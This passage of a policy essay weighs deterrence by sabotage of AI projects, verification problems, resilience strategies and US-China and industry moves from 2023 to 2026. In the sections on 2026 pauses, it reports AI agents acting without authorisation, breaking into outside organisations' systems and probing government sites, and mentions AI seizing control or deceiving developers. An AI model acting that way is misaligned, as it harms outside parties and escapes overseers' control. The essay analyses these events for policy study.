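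MIRI would set the line for sabotage threats much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other countries could see these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But states would then have to threaten each other over mostly harmless activities, and everyone would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

### Seeing the project in time

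Even a clear line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments can count chips and data centres, but that better algorithms may matter as much and are much harder to see. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost far less than comparable American systems.

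Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and progress could come in bursts too fast for them to follow. Spying could raise tensions, because the methods that reveal how far a rival has got can also be used to steal its work.

Arnold distinguishes two errors a government could make. It might miss a rival's real bid for dominance, or it might see such a bid in a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud-computing service. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 2% of a rival's large projects are bids for dominance, and analysts identify 90% of those but also flag 5% of the harmless projects. About 73% of their alarms would then be false.

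A very frightened government might still act on such an alarm. If it considered missing a real bid nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project, it should attack whenever the probability of a real bid exceeded 10%, and here that probability would be 27%. Greater fear would lower that threshold further. Each side would know this about the other, and Arnold warns that each might attack first because it expected to be attacked.

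Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would spy on each other and prepare for sabotage anyway. But a government that announces a policy of sabotage gives its rival a new reason to hide its work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state would reveal its hostile intentions if it hid or fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, but a state might also do these things merely because it feared a mistaken attack.

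MIRI points out that the paper's remedy is circular. The threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage and add agreed inspections later. That could work as long as the largest projects remain hard to hide.

### What a delay achieves

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined developer, since a state can rebuild what it has lost. Its essay reports that in tabletop exercises, where players act out a race, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other and both continue more slowly. The essay's author had not seen a scenario in which AI development stopped, even after open attacks. The sample is small, and players in a game may give up less readily than governments would.

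The threat of sabotage may not deter anyone from starting a project if sabotage cannot stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that halting a project leaves a state essentially as badly off as losing it to sabotage. A developer therefore might as well try.

In the LessWrong payoffs, at a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 0.5 and stopping is worth 0. If sabotage returned the developer to 0, any chance of its failing would make racing worthwhile. If the developer also lost 0.1 in wasted investment, it would hold back only if sabotage were more than 83% likely to succeed. If it lost 0.5, the threshold would be 50%.

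A rival could threaten greater harm by including targets unconnected with the AI project. MIRI points out that this would replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, which is usually more likely to escalate.

The developer's own fear of an accident makes a limited threat more effective. If the risk of catastrophe rose from 5% to 9%, racing alone would be worth only 0.1. A developer that stood to lose 0.1 to sabotage would then hold back once the chance of sabotage reached 50%, instead of 83%. Fear of a shared catastrophe may therefore do more to make the threat work than to lead a rival to make it.

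Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow development without stopping it permanently. Sabotaging large data centres would not stop researchers from improving chips and algorithms, which would eventually let developers manage without such centres. If the computing power needed for a given system halved every year, a project that required 100,000 chips today would need only 12,500 in three years, and a threat that worked against the larger project might not work against the smaller one.

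Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold off a bid for superintelligence for some years, until states have a more reliable system of inspections. They argue that a rival that raced on anyway would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods. They therefore disagree with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum more about how dangerous the standoff would be while it lasted than about whether the halt would be permanent.

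A temporary delay also affects relative power more than safety. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month delay to American projects alone would have erased that lead, while equal delays on both sides would have preserved it. The risk of losing control of AI would fall only if researchers used the extra time well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the standoff might encourage both countries to build AI systems that seek power over an adversary, which could make a loss of control more likely, though they concede that states might train such systems anyway.

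### Sabotage between nuclear powers

Sabotage could also start a war, so a state might deter its rival from attempting it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might reasonably prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American statements as proof that vague threats work. If such threats do work, they may protect American AI projects as well as power grids.

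The danger would grow if developers learned to defend themselves against covert sabotage, because MAIM would then depend on the threat of military attack, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn. They also observe that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. An American president who thought China was bluffing would not hold back, and Delaney notes that China did not follow through on many of its past "final warnings". Hendrycks and Khoja expect beliefs to adapt, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But belief in mutual assured destruction took years to develop, and by then people had seen what an atomic bomb did.

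Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China then takes action that delays American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. The product is about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But his second estimate already includes that delay, so the first two alone give its probability, which is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down.

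These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and raising each by ten percentage points would lift the final figure from 25% to 39%. They also leave out the case in which deterrence works best, where the United States expects sabotage and never starts to race, so China has nothing to delay.

Fear of losing control of AI could give even American officials a reason to accept the standoff. Delaney proposes judging each path by the chance that developers learn to make superintelligence do what they intend, multiplied by the value of the future that follows. Suppose a joint slowdown raised that chance from 50% to 80%. An American official should then prefer the slowdown if a future shared with China were worth more than 62.5% as much as one dominated by the United States. A 10% chance that the standoff ended in a nuclear war that left nothing of value would raise that threshold only to about 69%.

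Hendrycks and Khoja consider a bid for total dominance coercion, and sabotaging it self-defence. Even if that is fair, it doesn't make escalation less likely, because the government under attack would probably disagree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each rival to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the threat can work even if the victim cannot tell who carried out the sabotage. But a developer that doesn't know who attacked it also doesn't know whose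 conditions to meet, so it has no assurance that it can prevent another attack by complying.

Mazarr also sees a reason to hurry. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might be able to block the attack, so the threat could encourage a final sprint. He proposes a strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium", which has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
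- The United States gathers as much intelligence as it can about foreign AI programmes and about accidents and misuse.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
- It prepares its infrastructure, its AI industry and its population to withstand attacks and accidents.

Mazarr considers preparation the most important of the four, but it conflicts with MAIM. He wants the United States to protect and disperse its AI infrastructure so that a surprise attack can't cripple it. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain visible and vulnerable, and would treat extensive protection as a possible sign of aggression. If one country followed Mazarr's advice while its rival believed in MAIM, its defenses could provoke the rival to attack.

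The case for attacking a rival's project, or for trusting its promises, depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small and uneven advances, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. In that case an attack would seldom be worth the risk, and a state would give up little by promising not to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. A state that believed this would have little reason to trust a promise its rival could soon break without consequences. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders' perceptions matter as much as the facts, but thinks neither government currently expects such a leap.

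RAND's Rideout strategy rests on a similar idea. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their goal is to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or restrict its pace.

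The Rideout strategy might still encourage restraint by making defeat less frightening. In the earlier break-even example, where a catastrophe was nine times as bad as winning was good, a government would accept up to a 50% risk of catastrophe if defeat was four times as bad as winning was good, but only 20% if defeat was just as bad as winning was good. If resilience reduced the fear of defeat by that much, a government facing a 30% risk would hold back even if it feared catastrophe no more than before.

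Preparation could also make leaders bolder by convincing them they would survive an accident. If they came to think a catastrophe would be only four times as bad as winning would be good, the limit would rise from 20% to 40%, and the same government would race again. That confidence might be justified for a failed power grid or a limited attack, but preparation would offer little protection against a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

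## What governments and companies did as fear grew, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. None of the three companies announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the March letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

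A leader gives up almost nothing by saying that AI is dangerous, and a warning may even attract investors. Slowing down is better evidence of fear because it means losing sales, time or part of a lead, but only if the actor slows its own work. When the United States refuses to sell advanced chips to China, it slows China's work rather than its own, even though American chipmakers lose money.

### A promise about nuclear weapons

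At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had never said so together before. Six months earlier, Paul Dean, an American arms control official, had publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment, as the United States, Britain and France already had.

Fear of a shared disaster explains this promise well. If a computer mistook a false alarm for an attack and launched missiles, both countries could be destroyed, no matter which had the better AI. The gap in their AI capabilities explains little of it, since neither side would gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war.

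The promise about nuclear weapons required little change. American policy already kept a human in the loop, and the two presidents set no limit on training AI systems or on using them in other weapons. As rivals had in the Cold War, they found it easier to restrict how they would use a weapon than to stop building it. A promise about conventional forces would be a harder test of restraint, because an army that lets machines decide may win by acting faster.

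### Three summits in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. In Beijing, the two delegations worked on a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Both governments can fear such misuse and keep racing, because protecting a model from theft doesn't require slower training. Good security also helps whichever country is ahead, because its lead shrinks if someone steals its best model.

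By September OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had acted without authorisation, in some cases breaking into the computer systems of outside organisations. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations that month, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later Trump and Xi agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that they also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November.

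The dialogue's name is misleading. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American officials now use the term, or its abbreviation SI, for systems that already exist, so the dialogue may spend little time on superintelligence in the usual sense.

Fear of accidents is the most natural explanation for a channel for reporting them, and it may be why Trump accepted the channel. He would go no further because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails for that reason.

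Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described the plan in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which draws on the text the Treasury released, reports three expected results:

- The two sides would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.
- They would discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology.
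- Either country could promptly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models.

None of these would slow either country much. Testing before release also comes too late if a system causes harm during training, as some of the year's incidents suggest it can.

A week after the speech, officials had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the November talks, still due at that point, took place. The leaders' summit in Shenzhen followed two days later, but they had about an hour to discuss trade, Iran and much else.

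Use of the channel could still be good evidence of fear. A government that reports an accident reveals how capable its models are and invites criticism, and its rival may suspect a trick, as in the early-warning model. If Washington or Beijing reported a serious accident that the other could not have discovered, it would be giving up something for safety. Until then, the channel resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which made misunderstandings less likely while both sides kept building missiles.

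### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying, in one sentence, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second.

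The two governments left the agreement out of the written statements they released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither had explained how it would work. China's state news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This account is broader than Bessent's because it isn't limited to armies, but it is also vaguer and doesn't commit China to anything specific.

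If both armies kept the stricter rule, each would give up something it wants. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. In late September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. An army could also comply formally while its officers approved a machine's recommendations with little thought. An officer who approves sixty in an hour has one minute for each, and Liao worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on them. An inspector could not easily tell whether the officer had thought about them.

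Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", meaning that rivalry wouldn't undermine it. But the agreement doesn't restrain that rivalry either, since it leaves both countries free to build AI as fast as they can.

On 16 November, three days before the summit, Washington took a more expensive step to keep its lead. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. The best chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. The restrictions fit the capability explanation, but they would also fit fear that China might misuse or lose control of powerful AI. If American inspectors judged a Chinese project to be safe, a government that feared only accidents would relax the restrictions, while one that wanted to stay ahead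 would keep them.

Trade and diplomacy are a third explanation for the AI agreements. Trump and Xi both wanted calm relations and had extended their trade truce until January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes the consultant George Chen, who expected them to begin with easier subjects such as farm goods and leave chips and AI for later. A loosely worded understanding about military AI is similarly easy to reach. If diplomacy is the main reason for it, the next tariff dispute should be enough to stop the talks, but if both sides are afraid of AI, at least the alert channel should survive.

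### What Washington fears

Bessent has given several reasons for his interest in AI. In April 2026 he put the American lead over China at just three to six months (The Edge Singapore). In June he said the biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). But he had sought a larger role in AI policy earlier in the year, after banks warned that advanced models could expose payment systems, including the Federal Reserve's, to attack (Semafor, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*).

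He seems to have taken up the subject because of a security threat, but the threat did not make him want to slow down. He told CNBC that Chinese models were behind AI-based cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. His reasoning fits David Tan's saviour premium, so even sincere fear of AI gives him little reason for restraint.

"The reason China wants to discuss AI is because we are ahead," he said in June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Treasury Chief Predicts Oil Price Drop, Slower Inflation as Hostilities End*. If he is right, Beijing should lose interest as it catches up, but the history of the talks doesn't fit that prediction well. American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed under Biden, although China was then thought to be well behind. DeepSeek's R1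 model narrowed the apparent gap in January 2025, but talks became more frequent in 2026. They seem to have followed the general state of relations more closely than the gap between the two countries' models, though nobody outside the two governments knows how large each believes that gap to be.

After the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that America was leading in AI "by a lot" and that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", remarks that Frudd quotes. At the summit, he had called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

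These statements fit poorly with one version of the capability explanation, in which a country with a comfortable lead can be patient. Trump claims a comfortable lead but refuses to use it to slow down. Perhaps he thinks the lead is less secure than he says, or wants to make it decisive. Money could also explain his position, since he told Fox News he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

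A rule that expensive could still be worthwhile for someone who feared a catastrophe. A rule that cost $2 trillion and lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would pay for itself if the catastrophe would do more than $200 trillion of damage, which is less than two years of the world's economic output. Human extinction would be far worse. An official who rejects such a rule must therefore believe that it would hardly reduce the risk, or that the worst outcomes are nowhere near as bad as extinction. The first belief is reasonable if China would go ahead anyway, so a good way to find out what Trump fears would be to offer him a rule that bound both countries and that he could verify.

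### What Beijing fears

Chinese officials have described loss of control more plainly than American officials usually do. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, lists the possibility that AI systems will acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car, saying that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

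Ding's comparison treats safety as a way to go faster later, and Chinese policy has been consistent with that. Xi's main proposals in 2026 were about spreading AI. In July he urged countries to use open-source AI, warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", and said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as The Daily Jagran reports. He later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries.

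A government that was very afraid of losing control of AI would hesitate to encourage models that anyone can download and nobody can recall. China's lag in capability and its commercial interests explain Xi's proposals better than fear does, since free models attract users abroad and undercut American companies that charge for theirs. But today's open models may be too weak to frighten him. Beijing's response would be more revealing if a Chinese company built a system that failed a test for loss of control while a comparable American system was already on sale. China would lose part of the market if Beijing blocked the release, so blocking it would be the best evidence so far that Beijing acts on its warnings.

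Xi may want an international body for AI partly because it would give China more say over a technology in which America leads. At the Geneva talks in 2024, Chinese officials protested against American restrictions. If China offered to accept limits on its largest training projects, with inspections, in return for the same from America, its diplomacy would be harder to interpret as an effort to catch up.

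### Anthropic's condition for a pause

Companies have sometimes stated their reasons for restraint in published policies, which makes companies easier to test than governments. In September 2023, Anthropic pledged in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

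This comes close to a written statement of the capability explanation. There is also little sign that Anthropic's leaders had become less afraid. Seven months later, the company's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

At most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would be required to stop at any time, and in a close race none would. Each company would also judge its own lead, and could always point to a rival that might be about to catch up.

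Commercial interest could also explain the policy, since a company that cared only about revenue might well retain a promise it would rarely have to honour. The company's behaviour after a breakthrough would show which motive it had. If Anthropic judged itself a year ahead of its rivals and then spent several months of that lead on safety work, its condition would prove to have been sincere.

### Pauses after the incidents

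Although Anthropic had weakened its pledge six months earlier, it paused outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026).

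OpenAI went further in September after another incident, pausing other training, testing and operation of its most capable models wherever they used software tools. It would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

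These pauses are some of the best evidence for the fear explanation. The incidents suddenly made the danger look greater, and nothing suggests that either company had just gained a long lead. Each company stopped some of its work within weeks, whereas the superpowers kept adding warheads for years after scientists warned them about nuclear winter.

The August pauses were short, though. Bessent thought America was three to six months ahead of China, and two weeks is between 8% and 15% of that lead. A company could lose two weeks to an ordinary technical fault. The September pause was a bigger sacrifice because it had no fixed end and delayed a product OpenAI could have sold.

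Companies may also hold back for reasons other than fear of a global catastrophe. An agent that exceeds its authority is a bad product, and few businesses would give it access to their computers. Even in Tan's model, developers wait if they learn that their system is less likely to work safely. Liability is another reason to stop, since organisations can sue if an agent breaks into their systems.

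Concern about liability could explain why OpenAI paused training as well as a release, because in 2026 unreleased models caused trouble outside the companies developing them. A better test of motive would be how a company responds to a model that tries to deceive its developers in a sealed laboratory but harms no one. Fear of losing control would be a reason to stop work on that model, but a company worried only about lawsuits could continue.

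How a pause ends is also evidence of whether fear guides the developer. OpenAI would be acting consistently with fear of a catastrophe if it resumed training when new safeguards were ready. But if it resumed without new safeguards, just after a competitor released a better model, the capability gap would be the better explanation.

### Proposals to slow down together

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", the Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow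 pace of AI development* (2026).

Anthropic was willing to accept evaluators even if its rivals didn't, because evaluators needn't slow it down much. But it wanted its rivals to join it in any actual slowdown. In Roussel and colleagues' model, equally matched rivals behave this way over a wide range of fear, so the essay fits a stag hunt between companies that are truly afraid.

Praise for coordination would fit a prisoner's dilemma too, because a company that planned to cheat would also praise it and be glad if the others slowed down. A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma would look different only after the companies had agreed on a limit and each could see that the others were keeping it. The companies would then comply willingly in a stag hunt, but look for loopholes in a prisoner's dilemma.

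Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). He argues that each company can be trusted to stop when it sees a danger in its own product. That may be true of defects that would embarrass the company, but it is less likely to be true of risks that fall mostly on everyone else or that the company has convinced itself are small.

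On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not cover the speed of development. Three days earlier Trump had said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

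The desire to avoid stricter rules explains the accord at least as much as fear does. A company whose agents had broken into other people's systems had good reason to welcome a promise that was easy to keep, and even a company with no safety worries would have found it awkward to refuse. The accord would be a more meaningful restraint if an auditor told one of the six companies to stop a valuable training run and the company obeyed.

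The warnings have grown stronger since then. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He wanted researchers to act in ways "meaningfully different" from the default path, according to VOA. Wang had argued in 2025, with Hendrycks and Schmidt, that states would restrain one another by threatening sabotage, but his new essay appealed to the people building the technology. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

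Wang's essay expresses far more alarm than Zuckerberg had two months earlier, so people within one company can differ in how much they fear AI. The company's conduct depends on whose view prevails when a release is due. If Meta held back a model because of the danger Wang describes, and not because of a flaw that customers would notice, that would show that the fear in his essay had affected the company's decisions.

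### What the public wants

Voters' fear might restrain a democratic government even when its officials are confident. Surveys by the Pew Research Center, Gallup and Ipsos measured different aspects of that fear. Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt that promotes American technological leadership.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
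| Pew, United States, December 2022 | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited | 38% more concerned |
| Pew, United States, August 2023 | The same | 52% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Pew, United States, June 2025 | The same | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Gallup, United States, April and May 2025 | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly |
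| Gallup, same survey | Whether it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries | 79% important |
| Ipsos, 32 countries, April and May 2024 | Whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 83% agreed in China, 39% in the United States |

Americans' concern about AI rose sharply in the first half of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and then stayed about the same for two years. Companies built much more powerful systems during those years, so that level of concern evidently did not stop them. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, so respondents may have been concerned about job losses or faked videos without ever having thought about a catastrophe.

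At least 59% of Gallup's respondents must have given both answers, since 80% and 79% add up to 159%. Most Americans apparently want AI to be safer and also want their country to be ahead. To learn which matters more to them, pollsters would have to make them choose, for example by asking whether they would still accept slower development if it let China take the lead. Varying the size of China's lead would show how much danger people will accept to avoid falling behind.

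The Ipsos figures suggest that Chinese people are much less worried than Americans, though Ipsos's respondents in China were more urban, educated and well-off than the general population. If public fear drove policy, the US government should be more eager than China's to slow down. American officials talk mostly about winning, so either they don't share the public's fear or they draw the opposite conclusion from it, as Bessent does.
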